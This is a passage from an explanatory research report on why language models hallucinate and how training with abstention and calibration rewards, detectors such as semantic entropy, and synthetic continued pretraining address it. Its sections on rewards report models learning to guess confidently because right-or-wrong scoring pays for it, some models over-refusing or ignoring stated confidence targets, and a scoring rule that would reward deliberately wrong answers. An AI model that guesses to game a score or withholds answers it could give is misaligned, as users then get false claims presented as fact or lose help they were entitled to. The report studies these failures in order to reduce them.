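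The chat format contributes too. Post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) calls this a fundamental mechanism behind their miscalibration. It suggests that asking a model to check its own previous answer is a poor test of whether the answer is right.

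### Training that removes refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how right-or-wrong rewards affect abstention. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all of which were supposed to have answers. With each problem, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but they never rewarded this reply.

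The researchers then gave the models questions that have no answer. Some were maths problems with essential information missing, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located. All four models refused less often after training. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable maths problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30 per cent of the problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards.

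In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the problems with unanswerable variants and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table compares the two versions on UMWP and on SelfAware, the set of factual questions.

| Model | UMWP: declined after standard training (%) | UMWP: declined after mixed training (%) | SelfAware: declined after standard training (%) | SelfAware: declined after mixed training (%) |
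|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 |

This is some of the most direct evidence for the incentive account, because the training method and the models were the same and only the rewarded examples differed. The smallest model hardly changed, but it too learned to decline once unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of the training set. But accuracy on most sets of solvable problems fell by up to 5 percentage points, and on one set of 40 competition problems by up to 10. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55 to 45 per cent.

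The experiment doesn't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. All the solvable test questions came from mathematics and physics, so a model that declined 99 per cent of the unanswerable factual questions might also have declined many answerable ones. The models may also have recognized the unanswerable questions by their wording.

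The reward is a further reason for doubt, because "I don't know" still earned nothing on a solvable problem, the same as a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model should abstain when the probability that the problem has no answer exceeds the probability that its guess is right. It learns to detect faulty questions, but guessing is still the better choice when the model is certain that an answer exists and can't recall it, as with a person's birthday.

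### Reasoning models guess too

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. Some became less reliable in the process, as OpenAI's o3 did on questions about public figures. An overconfident mistake early in a chain of reasoning can also lead to a wrong final answer, so a longer chain isn't necessarily more reliable.

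Reasoning clearly helped in other tests, such as counting letters and telling similar scientists apart. Intermediate steps help when a model can work out an answer or check it against something else, but they can't supply a birthday that is missing from the weights.

A reasoning model's behaviour in that situation depends on the rest of its training. Both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini reason before they answer, but o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent.

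### How much the incentives explain

All developers face the same public leaderboards, so leaderboards alone can't explain why their models behave so differently. VentureBeat reported AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 51 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 48 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Models already differed in 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined far more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o, although accuracy scores mattered to both companies. Incentives explain why guessing is common, but how much a particular model guesses must also depend on its developer's choices about data, rewards and desired behaviour.

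Google's recent models also complicate OpenAI's claim that a good hallucination test has little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed far less than its predecessor, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the second-lowest hallucination rate on the revised questions. Both came out after Artificial Analysis began penalizing errors, while many other tests still gave no credit for abstaining. The timing doesn't prove that the test caused the improvement, but it shows that a developer can reduce guessing before the whole field changes its scoring.

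New scoring rules wouldn't be enough for a model with poor calibration. A model that assigns 90 per cent confidence to every answer but is right only 55 per cent of the time will answer every question under a target of 0.75, and lose an average of 0.8 points per question. The low score reveals the problem, but stating the rule doesn't correct the model's confidence, so its developer has to change how it is trained.

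Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore want leaderboards to publish calibration alongside accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam already reports calibration error, but OpenAI objects that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0 per cent confidence each time has a perfect calibration score. A leaderboard would need to report calibration together with the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers.

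Both proposals work best for questions with short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. Many requests to assistants are open-ended, such as for a biography with dozens of claims, and researchers have no agreed way to measure a model's confidence in a text like that. A choice between answering and saying "I don't know" also overlooks that a model may be able to leave out a doubtful date and still write the rest. WildBench, the only one of OpenAI's ten benchmarks that uses real users' requests, allows for partly correct replies, but its grading instructions can still favour an invented date over an admission of ignorance.

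## Detecting unreliable answers and training models to abstain

Developers can leave a model unchanged and add software that checks its answers, or they can train the model to state its confidence or decline to answer. Either way, the system will withhold some correct answers along with the false ones. A good method withholds many false answers for each correct one.

### Semantic entropy

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model may sometimes name the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this inconsistency into a warning signal. Their method has three steps:

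1. Software asks the model the same question several times (ten in the main experiments), with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. The software computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread over them.

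In the simplest version, $P(C_i)$ is the share of answers in group $i$, and the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_i P(C_i)\ln P(C_i)$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. Then

$$\text{SE}=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0, and if all ten differ, it is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. The system can decline to answer, warn the user or search the web when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

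Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as the score, reached 0.698. These models are now old, and sampling ten answers takes far more computation than giving one.

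The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats consistently. If a model with a cutoff in April 2026 is asked ten times in December 2026 who Home Depot's chief executive is, and names Ted Decker each time, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. A common misconception in the training text can produce the same result. The grouping step also causes false alarms. When LLaMA 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the software treated these as different answers and flagged a correct answer.

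### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal vectors, or hidden states, and predicts whether an answer is correct. It needs only one answer and can in principle catch errors the model makes consistently. However, researchers have to train it on answers already marked right or wrong, and it may work only on similar questions. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison performed worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets.

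Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found the same problem with a probe on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. After training on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions with accompanying paragraphs, the probe had a calibration error of 0.10 on similar questions. Its error averaged 0.38 on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

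Even the first figure overstates the probe's usefulness, because its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.55, barely better than chance. A classifier that assigns every answer the model's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. A probe that the researchers trained on mathematics was more useful in that subject, with an AUROC of 0.65, but its AUROC fell to 0.53 on other subjects.

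In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) built a more powerful detector by training a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. It outperformed the original model's P(True) scores on new TriviaQA questions (AUROC 0.852 versus 0.779) and on NQ-Open, a different question set (0.787 versus 0.648).

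Training the selector changed weights throughout the copied network, so it is not strictly a probe. But the pattern resembles the results for hallucination neurons, where a signal carried over better between sets of factual questions than between unrelated tasks. A detector that works on trivia therefore needs to be tested on mathematics or computer code before anyone uses it there.

### Rewarding abstention

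Ordinary training for reasoning seems to make models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Training for reasoning reduced the models' ability to abstain by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao also found that right-or-wrong rewards sharply reduced refusals. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but fail to explicitly refuse the unsolvable ones.

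The simplest remedy is to penalize errors in training as well as in tests. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TruthRL that awards 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk, so a developer who wants a more cautious model generally has to retrain it.

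Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence $q$ with every answer. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A correct answer earns 0.99 if the model states 90 per cent confidence and 0.19 if it states 10 per cent. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90 per cent confidence and −0.01 at 10 per cent.

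If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$E[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so giving a worse answer on purpose would lower it.

Some calibration scores lack this second property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with an honestly stated 50 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, which is higher.

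Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They kept both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest.

| Training | HotpotQA: correct (%) | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: correct (%) | Six other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
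| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one percentage point. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On the other datasets, RLCR halved the error, but it remained high. Even on HotpotQA, the model's confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of only 0.69.

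### Behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, arrive at the same reward by a different route. They start with a confidence target $t$ and award 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and $2t-1$ for an abstention. These values favour answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Suppose the system shows the model's answer only if the stated confidence $q$ is at least $t$. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, the reward for a correct answer is

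$$\int_0^q 1\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=2q-q^2$$

and the reward for a wrong one is $-q^2$. Both equal the RLCR reward. A model that learns to state its confidence well can therefore serve users with any target, as long as software compares the two numbers.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion weights, on mathematics. They measured how much abstaining, rather than answering every question, improved the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over all targets. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the logarithm of this improvement was 0.806 for one version of their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, abstaining multiplied the small model's ratio by 2.2 and GPT-5's by 1.2.

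The comparison makes the small model look more reliable than it is. It solved 38.5 per cent of the problems, while GPT-5 solved 68 per cent. The small model made better use of abstention, which raised its ratio from about 0.6 to 1.4 correct answers per error, but GPT-5's ratio was still higher, rising from about 2.1 to 2.6.

The training carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, a version trained to state its confidence gave correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones more often than the original model did, raising the AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar error, at 0.45. Wu and colleagues also describe the result as on par with Grok-4, but Grok-4's error was only 0.31, and GPT-5's was 0.10. The trained model answered only 6 per cent of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means it was still badly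 overconfident.

### Do models follow a stated target?

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four leading models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated confidence target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

Moon's own study, from November 2026, tested smaller open models and found that they barely responded to the target number in the prompt. The main set had 12 checkpoints, covering three stages of post-training for each of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The prompts stated the scoring rule with different targets, and some also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

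| Prompt | Abstained at target 0.5 (%) | Abstained at target 0.75 (%) | Abstained at target 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Scoring rule and the "I abstain" line | 93 | 91 | 92 |

The extra line more than quadrupled abstention. Raising the target had no useful effect, and without the line it slightly lowered abstention. A model that abstains often under a strict rule may therefore be responding only to the words "I abstain". One checkpoint made inconsistent decisions on 40 per cent of the questions, such as abstaining at one target but answering at a stricter one.

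Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B, one of eight other models with up to 32 billion weights, scored 0.46. Yet when it had to judge its own answers, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points, even with the "I abstain" line.

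### Training for stated targets

Wu and colleagues had tried to train this ability directly by varying the target in the prompt and adjusting the penalty to match. Their model ignored the target and declined to answer too often, even when the penalty was zero. He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages a reply.

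The division can erase the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Take a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions:

| Target | Reward for an error | Advantages with division: error, abstention | Advantages without division: error, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.58, 1.73 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −0.58, 1.73 | −2.25, 6.75 |

With the division, the model receives the same training signal at both targets. This happens in every group with only two different rewards, and a group whose replies all earn the same reward provides no signal. Most groups in training were of these two kinds.

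He and colleagues therefore dropped the division in their method, RLEC. Without it, a few strict prompts could dominate the training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. To prevent this, they multiplied all rewards for a given target $t$ by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. By the end, the reward was $1-t$ for a correct answer and $-t$ for an error. The scaling didn't change the best decision at each target. When they restored the division as a check, the model again ignored the target.

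They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 30 billion weights, on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 0.9 target. When the models had to answer every question, they did about as well as models trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

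The results were much worse on SimpleQA Verified, which tests obscure facts. The two models could answer only 5 and 8 per cent of the questions correctly. Their accuracy on the questions they attempted was on average 37 to 38 percentage points below the target, and both scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. He and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, which leaves few solvable questions to separate from the rest. But a model that lacks nearly all the answers should decline nearly all the questions, so abstention would have helped most on this benchmark, where RLEC was least successful.

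Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain using example decisions at targets of 0.5 and 0.9 instead of reinforcement learning. The trained model answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, a more lenient target it had not seen in training. Another version, trained on four targets, did answer less as the target rose. However, both versions largely stopped abstaining after a harmless change of wording. With the line "Keep your reply to a few words" added, they answered about 93 per cent of questions at a target of 0.75.

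### The accuracy-coverage trade-off

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Lower coverage can make a system look more accurate even if its knowledge hasn't changed. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured this with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects. They compared an ordinary prompt with an instruction to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. They also tested their own prompt, I-CALM, which asks for a confidence level, announces points for each outcome and adds principles such as always telling the truth. Their published rates imply these results per 100 questions:

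| Prompt | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Error rate among answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 | ≈45 | ≈52 | 53 |
| I-CALM | 56 | ≈36 | ≈20 | 36 |
| "I don't know" when uncertain | 29 | ≈23 | ≈6 | 22 |

The "I don't know" instruction cut the error rate by more than half, but it also halved the number of correct answers. To find out how many correct answers the instruction had suppressed, Zong and colleagues made the model guess after each abstention. The model had withheld 53 per cent of the answers it could have given correctly, compared with 19 per cent under I-CALM. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, the two prompts score about the same. I-CALM scores better when the penalty is smaller, and the "I don't know" instruction scores better when it is larger.

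The same instruction can also affect models very differently. With the "I don't know" prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70 per cent of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2 per cent.

Terven and colleagues found an even more extreme case when they calibrated Qwen3-14B's P(True) scores and released only answers that scored above a threshold. At a threshold of 85 per cent, the filter had an error rate of zero on TriviaQA, but it released answers to only two of 2,000 questions.

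Better detection can improve both coverage and accuracy, as their trained selector did. Averaged over thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent, it raised coverage from the filter's 20.2 per cent to 30.9 per cent and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 correct answers instead of 16, with about the same number of errors. Reinforcement learning on the same model brought no consistent improvement.

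On NQ-Open, the selector answered 9.5 per cent of the questions and 43 per cent of those answers were marked wrong, so it scored slightly worse than always abstaining. Some of these errors were probably correct answers in unexpected wording. A person using ChatGPT reviewed 150 replies from the two datasets and found that 40 of those the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give a corrected error rate, and correcting those replies did not establish a positive score on NQ-Open.

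### Longer answers

For longer texts, a detector has to judge each claim separately. Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to this task and tested it on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Software split the biographies into 150 claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the software computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it required many extra calls to the model for one short text.

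Wu and colleagues instead trained their model to state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so the system highlights doubtful steps instead of deleting them. The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so the researchers had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them can hide overconfidence, since ten steps at 80 per cent each give an overall confidence of 11 per cent. Using the lowest step confidence worked better for finding faulty steps. On BeyondAIME, that version ranked correct steps above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.719 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its confidence figures were still less accurate than Gemini's, with a calibration error of 0.26 against 0.13.

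## Teaching a model new facts by further training

A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know still can't name Home Depot's new chief executive. To get the name into the weights, a developer has to either train a new model from scratch or further train the existing one on text that contains the name. Further training is much cheaper, but a model rarely learns a fact from a single mention, and some ways of teaching it new facts make it less reliable about old ones.

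### The cost of starting again

A new model has to relearn everything, including the facts that haven't changed. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, put the training text of leading openly available models at 15 trillion tokens. They also report a training speed. A machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips processed 6,090 tokens per second while training Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. At that speed, one pass over the text would take

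$$\frac{15\times 10^{12}}{6090}\approx 2.5\times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds}\approx 78\ \text{years}$$

or about 5.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, this comes to about 11 million dollars. The estimate is rough. A large developer would use the chips more efficiently than a university group, but the work per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and many models have far more than 8 billion.

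*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, calls full retraining impractical for frequent updates. A new base model also needs its own post-training. Developers therefore let many months of changes accumulate before training a new model.

### What one training step does to a fact

Continued pretraining and fine-tuning both adjust existing weights to make chosen tokens more probable, but they differ in which tokens count. Continued pretraining applies the pretraining loss to every token of the new text. In fine-tuning on questions and answers, the loss is

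$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a question and $y_i$ its answer. The model learns to produce the answers but not the questions.

Suppose that after "The chief executive of Home Depot is", a model gives "Ted" a probability of 0.9 and "Richard" 0.001, and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. The new text continues with "Richard". The loss for this token is $-\ln 0.001$, or about 6.9, and its slope with respect to the logit $z_j$ of any token $j$ is

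$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j-y_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for "Richard" and 0 for every other token. The slope is therefore −0.999 for "Richard" and 0.9 for "Ted", and training moves each logit in the opposite direction. If one step changes the logits by a tenth of these amounts, the probability of "Richard" rises from 0.0010 to 0.0012 and that of "Ted" falls from 0.90 to 0.89. It takes about 45 such steps before "Richard" becomes the more probable of the two.

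Real training changes the logits only by changing the weights, which the model also uses for other prompts. A training step may so also make "Richard" more likely after "The chief executive of Lowe's is". The step directly improves the prediction only for the wording in the training text. How much it improves predictions for another wording depends on how much of the same computation the network uses for it.

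### Why one reading is not enough

Language models need far more text than people do. Yang and colleagues compare the 15 trillion tokens used to train a model with the fewer than 100 million a 13-year-old has learned from, a ratio of at least 150,000 to one. They estimate that a model must train on hundreds to thousands of different statements of a fact to learn it. They base this partly on research by Allen-Zhu and Li, which suggested that a model needs thousands of examples per fact.

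Varied wording matters as well as repetition. According to *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained directly on a small set of documents often memorizes particular wordings and then fails on questions phrased differently.

Rewording doesn't help much if every version states the fact in the same direction. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" struggles to learn that "B is A". A possible reason is that training on "Richard McPhail is the chief executive of Home Depot" makes "Home Depot" more probable after McPhail's name, but the loss has no term for the probability of McPhail's name after "The chief executive of Home Depot is". Causal tracing experiments by Meng and colleagues fit this explanation. They found that a network recalls a fact largely while it processes the subject's name, so a sentence that begins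 with McPhail may change what the network recalls about him with little effect on what it recalls about Home Depot.

Recent models still need many versions of a fact to learn it. Tang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B the contents of 200 short Wikipedia passages and then asked it 974 questions without showing it the passages. It answered 58.2 per cent correctly after training on five rewritten versions of each passage, and 70.7 per cent after training on 27. The researchers went up to 3,200 versions per passage, about 120 million tokens, or 4,000 times the length of the originals.

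### EntiGraph: turning a small corpus into a large one

Few companies have thousands of independent accounts of their own documents. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model write them, an approach they call synthetic continued pretraining. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its main entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. The model receives the document again with two or three of these entities and writes a text about how they are related. It does this for every pair and for some groups of three.
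3. The researchers continue pretraining a second model on all of these texts.

The variety comes from the number of combinations of entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and each combination gives a different way to present the same facts.

The researchers started with 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand these into 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many. They then trained Llama 3 8B on two passes through the result, mixing in some ordinary web text to limit the loss of old knowledge. The test had 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions, each of which named the article and its author so that the model could identify the text.

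| Model | Text available while answering | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | None | 56.2 |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieved passages | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | Retrieved passages | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | The whole article | 86.1 |

EntiGraph raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, 80 per cent of the 20.9 points that retrieval added. Training on the original articles four times instead made the model worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts may have harmed the model's general command of English, and that the articles stated each fact in too few ways. Training on simple paraphrases also worked much less well than EntiGraph. The researchers stopped producing paraphrases at 38 million tokens, when accuracy was clearly lower than with EntiGraph and rising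 more slowly.

The scores overstate what the model knows, because a guess is right a quarter of the time. If the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k+(1-k)/4$. On this simple assumption, EntiGraph training raised $k$ from 19 to 42 per cent, so the model still had to guess on more than half of the questions. Missing facts were only part of the reason, since $k$ was only 47 per cent with retrieved passages, even though retrieval found the right article for nearly every question. Many questions were evidently too hard for a model of this size even when it was given the text.

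The training took about 41 hours on the eight-chip machine, or some 330 chip-hours. That is about nine minutes of machine time per document, and roughly one sixteen-thousandth of the computation for one pass over 15 trillion tokens with the same model. These figures exclude generating the synthetic text. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo turn the articles into questions and answers. Training on these reached similar accuracy, but generating 28 million tokens of them cost more than $5,000, and Yang and colleagues describe EntiGraph's text as much cheaper overall.

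Some of the improvement might have come from GPT-4 Turbo's own knowledge, since it was a much stronger model than the one trained on its text. That can't explain the whole improvement, because the trained model did better than GPT-4 did without the articles. The researchers found no false statements when they checked part of the synthetic text by hand, but they warn that a harder source, such as a complex research paper, could lead to more errors.

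EntiGraph also affected how much the models hallucinated. The researchers trained the models further to follow instructions, then asked them to summarize articles from memory. GPT-4 split each summary into claims and checked them against the article. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles mostly added false claims. The EntiGraph model added more of the article's main points and only a few more false claims.

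### Why rewriting helps

Yang and colleagues offer a model of why the synthetic text helps even though it contains no information that the source lacks. In the model, entities are points and each fact is a link from one point to another. Training on a document teaches only the links it states. EntiGraph repeatedly picks two entities at random and, if the stated links form a path from one to the other, writes down that connection. For example, an article might state in one place that McPhail succeeded Decker and in another that Decker became chief executive in 2022. A text about McPhail and 2022 would connect the two facts.

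If $p$ is the share of possible links in the source, the share that the model knows after $t$ synthetic texts is approximately

$$\text{Acc}(t)\approx p+C\Bigl(1-\sum_k\mu(k)(1-a_k)^t\Bigr)$$

Here $\mu(k)$ is the share of links in group $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that one synthetic text adds a given link from that group. The texts add links that lie on many paths earlier than remote ones, so accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off. The observed scores fit this curve closely up to 455 million tokens and were still rising at that point.

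The constant $C$ sets the limit and depends on how many pairs the source connects. In the researchers' example with 100 entities, each possible link has a 3 per cent chance of appearing in the source. By their formula for large graphs, rewriting could eventually raise the share of known links to about 88 per cent. Rewriting can't supply a fact that doesn't follow from the source. If no document explains why Home Depot's board chose McPhail, the model won't learn the reason from any number of rewritten announcements.

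### Simpler methods and the comparison with retrieval

Tang and colleagues question whether the entity step is necessary. Their method, SPA, runs each document many times through seven fixed prompts for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. They tested it on the Wikipedia passages, on the 265 texts from the EntiGraph study with the same number of synthetic tokens, and on 609 articles with questions that combine several facts. They report that SPA matched or beat EntiGraph and several other complex methods on all three.

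They also found that methods that use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write good training text work well for small amounts of text. As the model writes more, the texts become too similar, and additional ones add little. In the Wikipedia experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own training text, so a stronger model is not always needed to write it, at least for short encyclopedia passages.

Researchers disagree about whether such training can replace retrieval. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports that existing methods have diminishing returns and still do worse than retrieval, even with more synthetic text or a stronger model to write it. It recommends combining synthetic documents with synthetic questions and answers, because results improve at different rates as more of each is added. Tang and colleagues mention a method called Active Reading, in which the model first devises its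 own study strategies for each document. On SimpleQA questions with answers in Wikipedia, models with about 8 billion weights trained this way outperformed models that were given the source text. Such training probably works better for short questions about single facts than for questions about a whole story. *Synthetic Mixed Training* and EntiGraph both report that a trained model can still benefit from retrieval.

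### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Developers also fine-tune models on thousands of question-and-answer pairs, and some of the answers will be new to the model. Several researchers had suspected that this teaches the model to make things up. A model trained to answer "Hubbard County" to a question whose answer it doesn't know may learn to give plausible answers to other such questions. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google.

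They first had to find out what the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different sample questions and answers. With each prompt, they collected one answer made of the most probable tokens and 16 answers with some randomness, 170 in all. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Most probable answer | Random answers | Share of questions (%) |
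|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Any result | 24 |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Any result | 23 |
| Weakly known | Never correct | At least one correct | 17 |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36 |

The questions covered 12 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or where a place is located. Each training set had 6,142 examples, so the researchers could vary the share of unknown facts without changing the amount of training. No person, place or other entity appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

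The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The researchers continued training for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned them all. The next table compares the test results at the peak with those after 50 passes.

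| Facts in the training set | All questions: at the peak (%) | All questions: after 50 passes (%) | Highly known questions: at the peak (%) | Highly known questions: after 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

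After learning 6,142 unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had always answered correctly before. Training on the natural mixture, in which about a third of the facts were unknown, did far less damage. The best training set consisted of facts that the model only sometimes got right, probably because practice with them helped it recall other facts it was unsure of.

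Gekhman and colleagues summarized the effect in a linear formula. If $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set, then

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3k-8.3u$$

A model that learns a training set of half known and half unknown facts should therefore lose about 4.2 percentage points of accuracy from learning the unknown half. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0 per cent to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes through the training set.

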